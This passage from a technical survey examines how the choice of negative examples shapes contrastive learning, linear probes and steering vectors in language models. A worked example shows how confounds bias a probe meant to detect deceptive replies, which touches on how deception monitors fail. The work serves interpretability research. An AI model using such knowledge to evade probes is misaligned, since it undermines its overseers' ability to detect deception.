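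*I-Con* (2025), which presents many learning methods as versions of a single one, revises the correction. After the subtraction, the model's outputs no longer form a probability distribution, which makes the method hard to extend to other tasks. *I-Con* changes the training target instead of the outputs, so that the target gives some probability to other examples also being positives.

### Harder negatives

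Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, favour negatives that the network currently places near the anchor. They use the distribution

q_β(x⁻) ∝ p(x⁻) · e^(β f(x)·f(x⁻))

restricted to examples of a different class from x. At β = 0 every true negative has its ordinary weight. At β = 2, a negative whose dot product with the anchor is higher by 1 gets about 7.4 times as much weight. In practice they reweight the negatives already in the batch, which takes two extra lines of code, and approximate the restriction to other classes with the subtraction of Chuang and colleagues.

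In InfoNCE, the hard-negative distribution q_β replaces p_neg in the density ratio, so hard negatives change the target as well as the precision. Robinson and colleagues prove that as β grows, the loss approaches its value under the worst possible negatives. The best embedding for that limiting loss puts all examples of a class at a single point and the points for different classes as far apart as possible.

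Hard negatives improved accuracy over SimCLR by 7.3 percentage points on STL10 and by 3 on CIFAR100, another set of small photographs. The small gain on CIFAR10 disappeared when there were many negatives. Training was also much faster, with 60 passes through the data on STL10 matching what SimCLR achieved in 400.

Raising β further did not always help. The examples nearest the anchor are also the most likely to belong to its class, and altered copies of one photograph give only a rough idea of what the rest of the class looks like. When Robinson and colleagues used labels to choose the positives, accuracy kept rising with β until it levelled off, which supports their view that false negatives were the cause.

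### Features that training ignores

The density ratio also determines which features of the data matter. Suppose that each speech recording has two independent features, the speaker's voice and the words. The ratio then splits in two:

p⁺(x)/p⁻(x) = [p⁺(voice)/p⁻(voice)] × [p⁺(words)/p⁻(words)]

If voices have the same distribution among positives and negatives, the first factor is 1 and the best score doesn't depend on voice. A network can't lower its loss by encoding a feature that doesn't separate the two sets.

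An experiment by van den Oord and colleagues fits this account. They trained networks on speech with different negatives, then measured how well a linear classifier could identify speech sounds from the networks' representations. Accuracy was 57.3% when the negatives came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. This is probably because a network can often identify the true continuation by voice when the speakers differ, but has to rely on the speech sounds when the speaker is the same.

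A model may not learn a feature, even one that separates positives from negatives, if another feature is enough for the task. Robinson, Sun and colleagues call this feature suppression in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021). They prove that when data has several independent, evenly distributed features and negatives are unlimited, an embedding can minimize the InfoNCE loss whether it encodes or discards any given feature. An embedding has limited room, and a single feature can be enough to bring matching images together and spread the rest out evenly.

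Experiments with artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture tested which features networks learn in practice. Across 33 networks, those with lower loss tended to encode colour better but shape and texture worse. Colour is easy to extract, and even an untrained network represents it well. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which every photograph had its own watermark in the corner. SimCLR's loss quickly fell to zero, which left little training signal for learning what the photographs showed.

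When trained with hard negatives, the networks encoded shape and texture better and colour worse. Robinson and colleagues explain this with a second theorem, under the same assumptions. If the anchor, its positive and all its negatives share some features, every best solution suppresses those features. An image that resembles the anchor in colour is a hard negative for a network that relies on colour, and training on many such negatives teaches the network to ignore colour. Researchers use the same principle deliberately when they match pairs, but matching can suppress features they wanted to keep as readily as nuisances.

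Their remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the network solve each comparison twice. The second time, they lower the positive's similarity to the anchor by a fixed amount and raise that of every negative, which makes the comparison harder to solve with the features the network already uses. This improved the encoding of colour, shape and texture together. The gains were smaller on real photographs. On ImageNet-100, for instance, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1%.

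Whether suppression is a fault depends on what the representation is for. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), a study of leukaemia diagnosis, defines suppression relative to a chosen list of features, as a failure to capture at least one of them. A network trained contrastively may entirely lose a feature it suppresses. Training a probe leaves the network unchanged, so a feature the probe ignores is still present in the activations, and a different comparison could recover it.

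### Naming a property is not enough

The strongest recent evidence that the comparison determines what a network learns comes from audio research. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) trained a model to match audio clips with text. Adding a large amount of speech raised its accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13% to 89%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising emotion from 35% to 21%.

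Tonmoy then tried two ways of restoring the emotion score. The first used 7,442 clips in which actors speak the same twelve sentences in six emotions. The second used 29,428 clips of everyday sounds whose captions named a vocal emotion or a sound such as laughter. After the same number of passes through the data, accuracy on emotion rose to 51% with the actors and stayed at 21% with the captioned clips. A caption such as "a man yelling, ducks nearby" mentions the yelling, but the model can tell the clip from its negatives by the ducks alone. When the actors speak the same sentence, the model has to use their tone of voice to tell the clips apart.

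The two collections differ in other ways too, and the actors' clips resemble the emotion test, which also uses acted speech. Tonmoy therefore ran a further experiment on the captioned clips alone. Rewriting the captions so that only emotion distinguished them raised accuracy on emotion by 8.9 points, averaged over three runs, with the audio unchanged. It also produced a smaller gain on speech that was not acted. Merely grouping clips from similar scenes into the same batch had no such effect. As in the experiments with colour and shape, the improvement came with a loss, in this case lower keyword accuracy.

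The actors' clips also complicate the advice to avoid false negatives. In random sets of 128 clips, 56% had a caption that exactly matched another clip's, which made many of the negatives correct answers, but the network still learned emotion. In this case, removing the easy alternatives mattered more than keeping correct answers out of the negatives.

Negatives can also introduce a shortcut. Search engines often learn from hard negatives, which are documents that look relevant to a query but don't answer it. These are usually high-ranking documents that nobody has marked as relevant, but as the search model improves, more and more of them turn out to be relevant. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested having a language model write the negatives instead.

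The search model failed almost completely when trained only on the written negatives, scoring 0 out of 100 on a Chinese search benchmark, compared with 68.8 when trained on negatives found in the document collection. With a mixture of both kinds, it scored 69.3 on that benchmark but did worse than with found negatives alone on the other three, in one case by 3.6 points. Many of the written negatives were vague or off-topic, and about a quarter fell into clusters containing only written negatives. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the search model learned to recognise machine-written text, which let it separate these negatives from real documents without judging relevance.

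They also tracked the training step by step and found that the written negatives soon became so easy that their weight in the loss fell more than a thousandfold. Their influence on the network's parameters did not shrink with that weight. It also pointed less and less in the direction that separates relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Better-written negatives alone would therefore not have solved the problem.

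Their solution changes both how the negatives are written and how the search model is trained. The language model first lists what a document must contain to answer the query, then writes a document that meets all but one of those requirements. During training, an extra term in the loss discourages the search model from giving written and found negatives systematically different scores. With both changes, the search model beat the one trained on found negatives alone by 1 to 3 points on all four benchmarks.

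## What the choice of negatives does to a linear direction

A probe is trained on fixed activations, so the choice of negatives can change only its direction and threshold. For simple distributions, we can therefore calculate the effect exactly. The effect of any one set of negatives is hard to calculate for search models and audio networks, because their representations change during training.

### The density ratio between two sets of activations

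With unlimited data, the best classifier's log-odds are again a log density ratio, now between positive and negative activations:

log p₊(h) − log p₋(h)

Suppose the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same covariance matrix Σ. This matrix records how much each coordinate varies within a class and how the coordinates vary together. Up to a shared constant, each log density is −½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ). Subtracting one from the other cancels the terms that are quadratic in h, which leaves

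log [p₊(h)/p₋(h)] = w·h + constant, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

This w is the Fisher discriminant. Fisher derived the same formula in 1936 without assuming Gaussian classes, by looking for the direction along which the class means lie furthest apart relative to the variation within the classes.

The difference in means, δ = μ₊ − μ₋, leaves out the factor Σ⁻¹. As *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out, δ and Σ⁻¹δ have the same direction when activations vary equally in every direction within a class. If the two classes have different covariances, the quadratic terms no longer cancel. The direction in which the log-ratio rises fastest then depends on the activation, so no single direction is right for all activations.

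Two papers connect this ratio to steering formally. *ODESteer* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that if both classes are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the log-ratio rises fastest along the difference in means, μ₊ − μ₋, which is the vector that difference-in-means steering adds. When a logistic probe estimates the log-ratio, the estimate rises fastest along the probe's weight vector. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) extends this interpretation to methods that rotate activations instead of shifting them. One of these, SphericalSteer, corresponds to negatives spread evenly over all directions, which would have no influence on the result. In practice, it takes its target from the difference in means, so the actual negatives still affect the result.

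Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a closer estimate of the ratio improves steering. They compared a linear probe with a classifier that uses polynomial features, whose direction changes with the activation. They steered Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that prompt models to repeat common falsehoods, and measured truthfulness and informativeness as a combined score. The model scored 54% with the linear probe, 62% with a single step using the polynomial classifier, and 63% with many small steps using that classifier, so most of the gain came from the better estimate.

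Both papers take the two sets of activations as given and use the link to design new steering methods. The conclusions about negatives in the examples below are deductions from the formula, not published results.

The formula contains μ₋, and no later step removes it. Noise-contrastive estimation can cancel the noise, as *Calibrating simplified vine copulas with a noise contrastive estimation approach* (2026) does, but only because the experimenter knows the noise density. Nobody knows the density of a language model's activations on random text. If a new negative set shifts the mean by a, the difference in means changes from δ to δ − a, and the discriminant from Σ⁻¹δ to Σ⁻¹(δ − a). More data will not undo this change, because the quantity being estimated is different.

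*EasySteer* (2025), a steering toolkit, treats two kinds of negatives as interchangeable, requiring only that they be "either opposite to or independent of the target concept". The two kinds give the same direction only if replacing one with the other moves μ₋ along δ.

### A worked example

In a simple example, three coordinates measure how deceptive a reply is, how much it plays a role and how far it breaks its instructions. The deceptive replies in the positive set average (2, 1, 2), so they also play a role to some extent and break their instructions a good deal. The direction we want is the deception axis, (1, 0, 0). We measure how close a contrast between positives and negatives comes to this axis by the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

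Using random text, at (0, 0, 0), as negatives gives a difference in means of (2, 1, 2), which has length 3 and a cosine of 2/3, or 0.67, with the deception axis. Honest role-play that obeys instructions, at (0, 1, 0), gives (2, 0, 2) and a cosine of 0.71. Removing role-play raises the cosine only slightly because the difference still includes instruction-breaking, the larger confound. Honest role-play that breaks instructions, at (0, 1, 2), gives (2, 0, 0) and a cosine of 1. These negatives differ from the positives only in deception, which Wang and colleagues require for a steering vector to isolate its concept.

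If the coordinates vary independently within each class, with variances of 1, 1 and 4, the discriminant divides each coordinate of the difference in means by its variance. With obedient role-play as the negatives, this changes (2, 0, 2) to (2, 0, 0.5) and raises the cosine from 0.71 to 0.97. Instruction-breaking gets little weight because it varies so much within each class that it does little to distinguish the classes.

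This repair works only if the confound varies within each class. Suppose the honest replies all obey to about the same degree and the deceptive ones all disobey to about the same degree, so that the variance of instruction-breaking is 0.25 instead of 4. The discriminant becomes (2, 0, 8), and its cosine drops to 0.24, far below that of the plain difference in means. A discriminant most amplifies confounds that hardly vary within a class, such as a fixed instruction at the start of every positive prompt.

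Testing a probe against the kind of negatives used in training would not expose the problem. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give the standard formula for the AUROC of a direction w when scores within each class follow a bell curve:

AUROC = Φ(s/√2), with s = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

Here s is the gap between the average scores of the two classes in the test, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With variances of 1, 1 and 4, the example gives these results:

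| Negatives | Difference in means | Its cosine | Discriminant's cosine | AUROC of the difference in means against the same negatives | AUROC against honest role-play that breaks instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | (2, 1, 2) | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Honest role-play that obeys | (2, 0, 2) | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Honest role-play that breaks instructions | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

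A probe trained with random text as negatives and a probe trained with close look-alikes of the positives both score 0.92 against their own negatives. Their scores differ only when both are tested on the look-alikes.

Mixing negatives helps too. If half are random text and half are honest role-play that breaks instructions, the average is (0, 0.5, 1). Compared with random text alone, this mixture raises the cosine of the difference in means from 0.67 to 0.87 and that of the discriminant from 0.87 to 0.98. The discriminant also benefits because role-play and instruction-breaking vary more among the mixed negatives, which lowers their weight.

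Honest replies that break instructions even more than the deceptive ones do, at (0, 1, 3), overcorrect and give the direction (2, 0, −1). The cosine is still 0.89, but instruction-breaking now shifts the probe's score toward honesty.

In a real network, we don't know in advance which directions represent deception and role-play, and they may not be perpendicular. The cosine is also a poor guide to how well a probe will work. Ying and colleagues compared probes trained on one dataset with probes trained on the dataset used for testing. The ordinary cosine between the two explained as little as 6% of the variation in AUROC. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data explained at least 93% in every condition, because the weighted cosine ignores directions in which the data do not vary.

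Druc, Balu and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in practice in *Concept Activation Vectors for Generating User-Defined 3D Shapes*. They trained a network to encode ellipsoids with a bump and wanted a vector that controlled the bump's height. Contrasting high bumps with random shapes was enough when all the ellipsoids had the same proportions. When the proportions also varied, they found they needed to contrast high bumps with low ones, and the resulting vector changed the height without affecting the rest of the shape. In a separate network for car designs, a "sport" vector made by contrasting sport cars with sedans produced wider and larger cars than one made by contrasting them with random cars. They judged these results by eye and used nine examples to define the sport concept.

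### What more samples can fix

A researcher never has μ₊ and μ₋ themselves, only averages over the examples collected. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, therefore treat a concept vector as a random quantity, which would come out differently with another draw of examples. For n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the difference in means has

- expected value μ₊ − μ₋
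- covariance Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of the two classes. Larger samples shrink the covariance but leave the expected value where it is. A million random texts would give (2, 1, 2) almost exactly, and the cosine with deception would still be 0.67.

The formula also implies that extra negatives can improve precision only up to a limit. With 50 positives, 50 negatives and equal covariances, the total is Σ/25. Unlimited negatives would reduce it to Σ/50, and only more positives could reduce it further.

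Schnoor and colleagues also link the difference in means to ridge regression, which Kim and colleagues' concept vectors can use as their classifier. Ridge regression fits the labels +1 and −1 with a linear function and adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weight vector w. To find w, it subtracts the sum of the negative examples' activations from the sum of the positive examples' activations, then multiplies the result by the inverse of a matrix that combines the spread of the activations with λ. When λ is large relative to the spread, the inverse shrinks every direction nearly equally, so with equal class sizes w points nearly along the difference in means. A smaller λ keeps some of the correction for variance.

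They warn that concept vectors can depend strongly on the "rather arbitrary" choice of examples without the concept. To illustrate this, they altered a concept vector in a small image classifier to push its sensitivity scores for three classes towards signs they had chosen in advance. This attack is a deliberate worst case, and they leave open how far ordinary choices of negatives distort such scores.

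Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured how much the vectors vary when the positives stay fixed and only the random negatives change. They computed 50 vectors at each sample size, using between 10 and 300 random negatives. The variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random negatives, across images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. They also proved this rate for logistic regression, support vector machines and the difference in means.

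The difference in means followed the 1/N rate more closely than the logistic vector did. In the curves they fitted to one layer of ResNet-50, an image network, going from 10 to 300 negatives cut the variance of the difference in means about 21-fold and that of the logistic vector only about 7-fold, compared with the 30-fold that 1/N implies. They recommend the difference in means with as many negatives as is practical, partly because it needs no training and, by an estimate they cite, runs about 46 times faster.

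Quantities computed from the vector can stay unstable after the vector has settled. One example is the share of zebra pictures for which moving along the "striped" vector raises the network's score for "zebra". Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of this share often stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to pictures that hardly respond to the vector, for which a tiny change in direction can turn a small positive response negative. They recommend averaging this measure over several runs with modest samples.

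Their proof for logistic regression assumes that the vector converges as N grows. Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, prove that it does for logistic regression without a penalty when the positives are fixed and the number of negatives grows without bound. The limit depends on the whole distribution of the negatives but only on the mean of the positives. In effect, the classifier replaces the positives with a hypothetical distribution that has the same mean and is otherwise as close as possible to the negatives, then finds the best way to distinguish the negatives from this distribution.

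For Gaussian negatives, we can work out the answer. The imaginary distribution is the negative density multiplied by e^(w·h) and rescaled, which moves its mean from μ₋ to μ₋ + Σ₋w. Setting this equal to the mean of the positives gives

w = Σ₋⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

This discriminant corrects only for variation among the negatives. With a few dozen deceptive replies as positives and thousands of uniformly obedient ones as negatives, the spread of the obedient replies determines how much weight instruction-breaking gets. If the obedient replies have a variance of 0.25 on that feature, the cosine is 0.24 no matter how much the positives vary.

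The limit exists only if the negatives surround the positives' mean, so that some negatives lie beyond it in every direction. Even then, *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (Goldman and Zhang, 2022) shows that with Gaussian negatives, the variance of the logistic direction grows exponentially with the number of standard deviations between the negatives and the positives' mean. The density chasm has a similar cause, since few or no negatives fall where they would help fit the classifier. The difference in means avoids this problem because its covariance doesn't depend on how far apart the classes are.

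### Positives among the negatives

Random text may contain some deception, and researchers sometimes include positives among the negatives on purpose. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes the common shortcut of using the full dataset, positives included, as the negative set when there are no matched negatives.

Suppose that a share τ of the negatives are typical positives, with mean μ₊. The difference in means becomes

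μ₊ − [(1 − τ)μ₋ + τμ₊] = (1 − τ)(μ₊ − μ₋)

The vector gets shorter but keeps its direction. With τ = 0.2, it loses a fifth of its length, which a steering coefficient 1.25 times as large offsets. Schnoor and colleagues derive the same result for FastCAV, a method that subtracts the combined mean of both classes. With equal class sizes, its vector is half the difference in means. The correction for false negatives in contrastive learning would therefore only restore the vector's length.

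The discriminant also keeps its direction if the classes share a covariance. Ying and colleagues use the fact that pooling two such classes adds variation only along the line between their means. The contaminated negatives therefore have covariance Σ + τ(1 − τ)δδᵀ, and the extra term changes only the discriminant's length.

Contamination still makes the estimated direction less precise. If half the negatives are hidden positives, the difference in means is half as long but its sampling error is no smaller, so estimating the direction with the same precision takes about four times as many examples. The full-dataset shortcut avoids this problem because it reuses the labelled positives themselves, so the error shrinks along with the vector.

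All this assumes that the hidden positives are typical. If their mean is m instead of μ₊, the difference in means is

(1 − τ)(μ₊ − μ₋) + τ(μ₊ − m)

and the second term turns the vector towards whatever sets the labelled positives apart from the hidden ones. Suppose a fifth of the random text is quiet deception that involves no role-play and breaks no instructions, at (2, 0, 0). The vector becomes (1.6, 1, 2), and its cosine with deception falls from 0.67 to 0.58. Hidden positives are probably atypical in many datasets, since a researcher who searches for deception will find and remove the obvious cases first.

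### Probes that depend on a few examples

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves that logistic regression finds the Fisher discriminant if the classes share a covariance and data are unlimited. Ying and colleagues found that switching between the two methods made little difference to their comparisons on activations from Llama and Qwen models. With limited data, though, a linear boundary can often separate the training examples perfectly, and a logistic probe may then find a different direction.

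Perfect separation is common because activations have so many coordinates. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, a flat boundary can almost always separate the classes, even if the labels are random. In the datasets that Ying and colleagues used, the class means lay more than 20 standard deviations apart along the discriminant, though small samples in high dimensions inflate such estimates. Between Gaussians, a gap of 20 standard deviations corresponds to a divergence of 200 nats, ten times the level at which Rhodes and colleagues found density-ratio estimates unreliable.

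On separable data, an unpenalised logistic probe has no best solution, because once its weight vector w separates the classes, making w longer makes every prediction more confident and always lowers the loss. As w grows, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the gradient. The gradient from an example that scores m on the correct side is scaled by 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.00005 at m = 10. The factor for the nearer example is about 2,600 times as large, and almost 9 million times as large after w doubles in length.

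In the end, w points along the maximum-margin direction, which is perpendicular to the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) notes that this boundary depends mainly on those nearest examples and not on the class means and covariances. A strong penalty on the length of w stops its growth early, while many examples still influence its direction. In a lightly penalised probe, w grows for longer and ends up close to the maximum-margin direction.

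A single negative can determine the maximum-margin direction while barely changing the difference in means. Suppose deceptive replies are at (2, 1, 2), 99 random texts are at (0, 0, 0), and one honest role-play that breaks instructions is at (0, 1, 2). The difference in means has a cosine of 0.67 with deception, with or without the role-play. The maximum-margin direction runs from the role-play, which is the nearest negative, to the deceptive replies. This direction is (2, 0, 0), so its cosine with deception is 1.

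One mislabeled negative can harm a direction as much as one good look-alike improves it. If the hundredth negative is instead a deceptive reply at (2, 0, 0) mislabeled as honest, the maximum-margin direction becomes (0, 1, 2). Its cosine with the deception direction is 0, so the probe's score does not depend on deception. The difference in means still has a cosine of 0.66.

*The Geometry of Truth* describes a further difference that can arise without a confound. Suppose a network represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't perpendicular to it. If the unrelated feature varies equally among true and false statements, the difference in means recovers the truth direction. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from it, which reduces interference from the other feature. The tilt improves classification on similar data, but the probe's weights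 no longer match the direction along which the network represents truth.

### Which results carry over

The table below sorts results from contrastive learning by how far they apply to probes and steering vectors. "Exactly" means the same mathematics holds under the stated conditions. "By analogy" means a different mechanism has a similar effect.

| Result in contrastive learning | Does it carry over? | For probes and steering vectors |
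|---|---|---|
| The best classifier learns the log density ratio. | Exactly | For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the ratio's direction is the Fisher discriminant. Otherwise, a linear probe only approximates the ratio. |
| A known noise density cancels out, so the noise doesn't affect the target. | Not at all | Nobody knows the density of the negatives, so they remain part of the target. |
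| The number of negatives per positive changes only a constant. | Exactly, if the log-ratio is linear | If it isn't, a large surplus of negatives can turn a logistic direction. |
| A feature with the same distribution in both sets drops out. | Exactly for the difference in means | Equal averages are enough. The discriminant may still use the feature if it varies together with one that differs. |
| False negatives compress the scores without reordering them. | Exactly, if the hidden positives are typical | The difference in means gets shorter but doesn't turn. Atypical hidden positives turn it. |
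| More negatives make the estimate more reliable. | By analogy | Scatter from random negatives falls roughly as 1/N, but the scatter from the positives remains. |
| Noise far from the data makes the density ratio hard to estimate. | By analogy, for logistic probes | The variance of the direction grows exponentially with distance. The difference in means is unaffected. |
| Hard negatives change which features a network learns. | By analogy | The activations stay fixed. Look-alikes move the average of the negatives or the nearest examples, and so turn the direction. |
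| A network can lose a feature that it doesn't need for the comparison. | Not at all | The feature stays in the activations, and another contrast may recover it. |
| A formula gives the noise that makes the estimate most precise. | Not at all | The formula assumes a target that is the same for every choice of noise. |

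## Experiments that change the comparison set for concept and steering vectors

The formula for the difference in means, μ₊ − μ₋, implies that a new negative set changes the vector's direction unless it moves μ₋ along the line through μ₊ and the old μ₋. Testing this on a real network requires changing the negatives while keeping the positives, model, layer and method fixed. Few published experiments do that. The cleanest ones switch from no negatives to average text, or from opposites to neutral sentences. Most others also change the positives, or keep the same negatives and change what happens to the vector afterwards.

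### Subtracting the average activation

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) compares two vectors. The first uses no negatives and is simply the mean activation of a target dataset, such as a set of fantasy stories. The second subtracts from that mean the mean activation of a sample of training text, which serves as a very general set of negatives, a step called mean-centring.

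The subtraction matters because a language model's activations are not spread evenly around zero. They share a large offset that has little to do with what any particular text is about. Jorgensen and colleagues write each activation in the target dataset as

x = αf + b + v

where f is the direction for the target behaviour, b is the shared offset and v is whatever is peculiar to that text. Averaging over many texts makes v small and leaves αf + b. The average over training text is roughly b, so the difference between the two averages is roughly αf.

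Suppose b is perpendicular to αf and ten times as long. The uncentred vector then has a cosine of 0.10 with f. Uncentred vectors for two unrelated genres would have a cosine of 0.99 with each other, because both are almost entirely b.

Something close to this happened in GPT-2 XL. For each of three genres, Jorgensen and colleagues listed the vocabulary items that had the largest dot products with the genre's vector. These are the top three:

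| | Fantasy | Science fiction | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mean-centring | enchanted, mystical, magical | humankind, humanity, mankind | exhilar, victorious, triumph |
| Without | unthinkable, enormous, massive | unthinkable, enormous, massive | unthinkable, enormous, massive |

Mean-centring also helped at some layers on simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital. The uncentred vector was the average activation over prompts containing worked examples of the task, and it was added to a bare prompt such as "England:". In GPT-J-6B, subtracting the average activation over training data from this vector raised accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2% to 45.7%, averaged over six tasks. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French. Accuracy did not improve at some other layers, and the strength of the shared offset did not seem to predict where it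 would, so the offset probably doesn't fully explain the gains.

These comparisons isolate the negatives, but only crudely, because any negative set drawn from the same layer of the same model would remove b. The results are good evidence that a vector needs some negatives, but they don't show much about whether average text is a good choice. A further test, on GPT-2 Small, compared mean-centring with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. The mean-centred vector, made from loving texts minus the training average, produced less toxic and more positive continuations of toxic comments. That test also changed the positives, from a single word to a whole dataset, so it doesn't isolate the negatives.

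Someone who wants many related vectors, such as one for each emotion, can also subtract the average of the whole family. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), cited by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, identified emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that interventions along them influence the model's behaviour. With neutral text as the baseline, every emotion vector would also contain whatever emotional texts have in common. Subtracting the average over all the emotions would remove that common part, but each vector would then depend on which emotions were included. Suppose joy has a pleasantness of 1, surprise 0, and sadness, fear and anger −1 each. The average is −0.4, so the vector for surprise gets a pleasantness of 0.4, although surprise is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

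### Opposites, neutral sentences and explicit absence

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues kept the positive sentences fixed and replaced only the negatives. They wrote sentences on 24 topics for each of three concepts (sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression), with several versions of each sentence. For each choice of negatives, they computed the difference in means on some topics and measured how much of the difference on unseen topics lay along the same line. They expressed this as a share of squared length, so 25% corresponds to a cosine of 0.5.

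In a second test, they trained a classifier on activations to distinguish the opposite poles, such as positive and negative sentiment, and froze it. They then scaled the vectors to a matched length, added each one to the activations of unseen sentences, and recorded how far the classifier's standardised score moved towards the positive pole. The table gives the results of both tests for Llama 3.1 8B.

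| Positives | Negatives | Example of a negative | Share carried over to new topics | Shift in classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | Opposite | "I found the film painfully dull." | 24% | 0.24 |
| | Neutral description | "I watched the film in the evening." | 53% | 0.06 |
| | Neutral attitude | "I had no strong feelings about the film." | 88% | 0.03 |
| Left-wing policy | Opposite | A preference for private health coverage | 14% | 0.40 |
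| | Neutral description | A remark that the public is discussing proposals | 62% | 0.03 |
| | Undecided | "I have not settled on a policy preference." | 58% | 0.07 |
| Symptom of depression | Flourishing | "My usual hobbies fill me with excitement and delight." | 23% | 0.21 |
| | Ordinary functioning | "My usual hobbies interest me about as much as before." | 35% | 0.08 |
| | Explicit absence | "My usual hobbies have not lost their ordinary appeal." | 80% | 0.01 |

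Within each concept, vectors that carried over better to new topics generally moved the classifier less, although OLMo's sentiment vectors were an exception. For depression, explicit absence had both the largest share and the smallest shift in all five models tested.

The example sentences suggest why. A sentence like "I had no strong feelings about the film" works for any topic if one noun is changed, and a sentence that denies a symptom tends to contain "not". Wording that recurs in every negative adds the same component to every difference. Suppose that each topic's difference has a shared part of length 1 for the property and a part of length 2 specific to the topic, and that all these parts are perpendicular. The differences for two topics then have a cosine of 0.20. If a fixed phrase adds another perpendicular part of length 3 to every difference, the cosine rises to 0.71, but the property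 accounts for only a tenth of the squared length of the part they share. A direction can therefore be very stable across topics because it tracks the wording of the negatives.

The classifier results need some discounting because the classifier had learned to separate opposite poles, which favours the opposite contrast. Still, the gap is larger than a small unwanted opinion component would produce. In the earlier film example, the absence contrast (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with favourability, so at equal length it would keep 71% of the effect. Averaged over all models and concepts, the real vectors made with neutral negatives kept 19%, with a shift of 0.055 compared with 0.294 for the opposite contrast. On political stance in Qwen 2.5 3B, they shifted the score slightly the wrong way.

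### What the negatives contribute to a conceptor

The main subject of Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues is the conceptor, which represents a concept by several directions instead of one. A conceptor is a filter. It takes the activations in a collection, finds the directions along which they vary around some centre c, and keeps each direction in proportion to

r / (r + λ)

where r is the variance along that direction and λ is a setting that controls how much the filter removes. With λ = 1, a direction of variance 9 keeps 90% of its length and a direction of variance 0.1 keeps 9%.

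They fitted conceptors to both poles together, to the positives alone and to the negatives alone, using the same number of sentences each time. They then measured how much of the positive–negative difference in an unseen group of texts was covered by each fit's 20 strongest directions. When each fit was centred on its own mean, fitting both poles covered more of the difference than fitting the positives alone in all 15 combinations of model and concept. For sentiment in Gemma 2 2B, coverage was 75.5% with both poles and 52.3% with the positives alone.

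When all the fits were centred on the average of both poles, fitting both poles won in only 4 of the 15 combinations, all for political stance and by at most 1.6 percentage points. In Gemma 2 2B, the positives alone now covered 78.1% of the sentiment difference, slightly more than both poles together.

The algebra accounts for most of this. A conceptor fitted to positives around a centre c depends on the matrix

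R₊ + (μ₊ − c)(μ₊ − c)ᵀ

where R₊ is the covariance of the positives. If c is the positives' own mean, the second term vanishes, and the filter reflects only how the positives differ among themselves. If c is midway between the two class means, μ₊ − c is half the difference in means, and the second term becomes δδᵀ/4. Fitting both poles in equal numbers produces exactly the same term. The negatives were therefore mainly supplying a location. Once their mean had helped to fix the centre, the individual negative sentences added little. The shared-centre fits do not dispense with negatives, since nobody could compute that centre without them.

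The centre matters again when the aim is to strengthen whichever pole a sentence already expresses, making praise warmer and criticism harsher. Adding a fixed vector can't do this, because it pushes every sentence the same way. A conceptor can amplify each activation's distance from the centre:

h′ = h + t C(h − c)

where C is the filter and t sets the strength. With 20 directions and a fit to opposite poles, this raised the classifier's average score for the correct pole on both sides in all 30 conditions, which covered five models, three concepts and two ways of setting the strength. With neutral negatives in place of the opposite pole, it did so in 7 of 30. The comparison does not isolate the negatives' effect on the direction, because the new negatives also move the centre.

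Including both poles is not enough. In a control, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues put positive and opposite sentences together on one side and neutral sentences on the other, then amplified along the line between the two means. None of the 30 conditions improved both poles. In the film example, the average of the wonderful film at (1, 1) and the awful one at (−1, 1) is (0, 1). Subtracting the two-hour film at (0, 0) leaves a direction for opinion alone, so amplifying it strengthens neither film's verdict. In 119 of the 120 real fits, both poles lay on the same side of the centre, so amplification pushed them the same way.

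All these scores come from a fixed classifier applied to edited activations. A separate experiment compared steering methods on generated text, but it always used opposite poles as the negatives, so it doesn't show which negatives would produce better text.

### Look-alike requests and refusal

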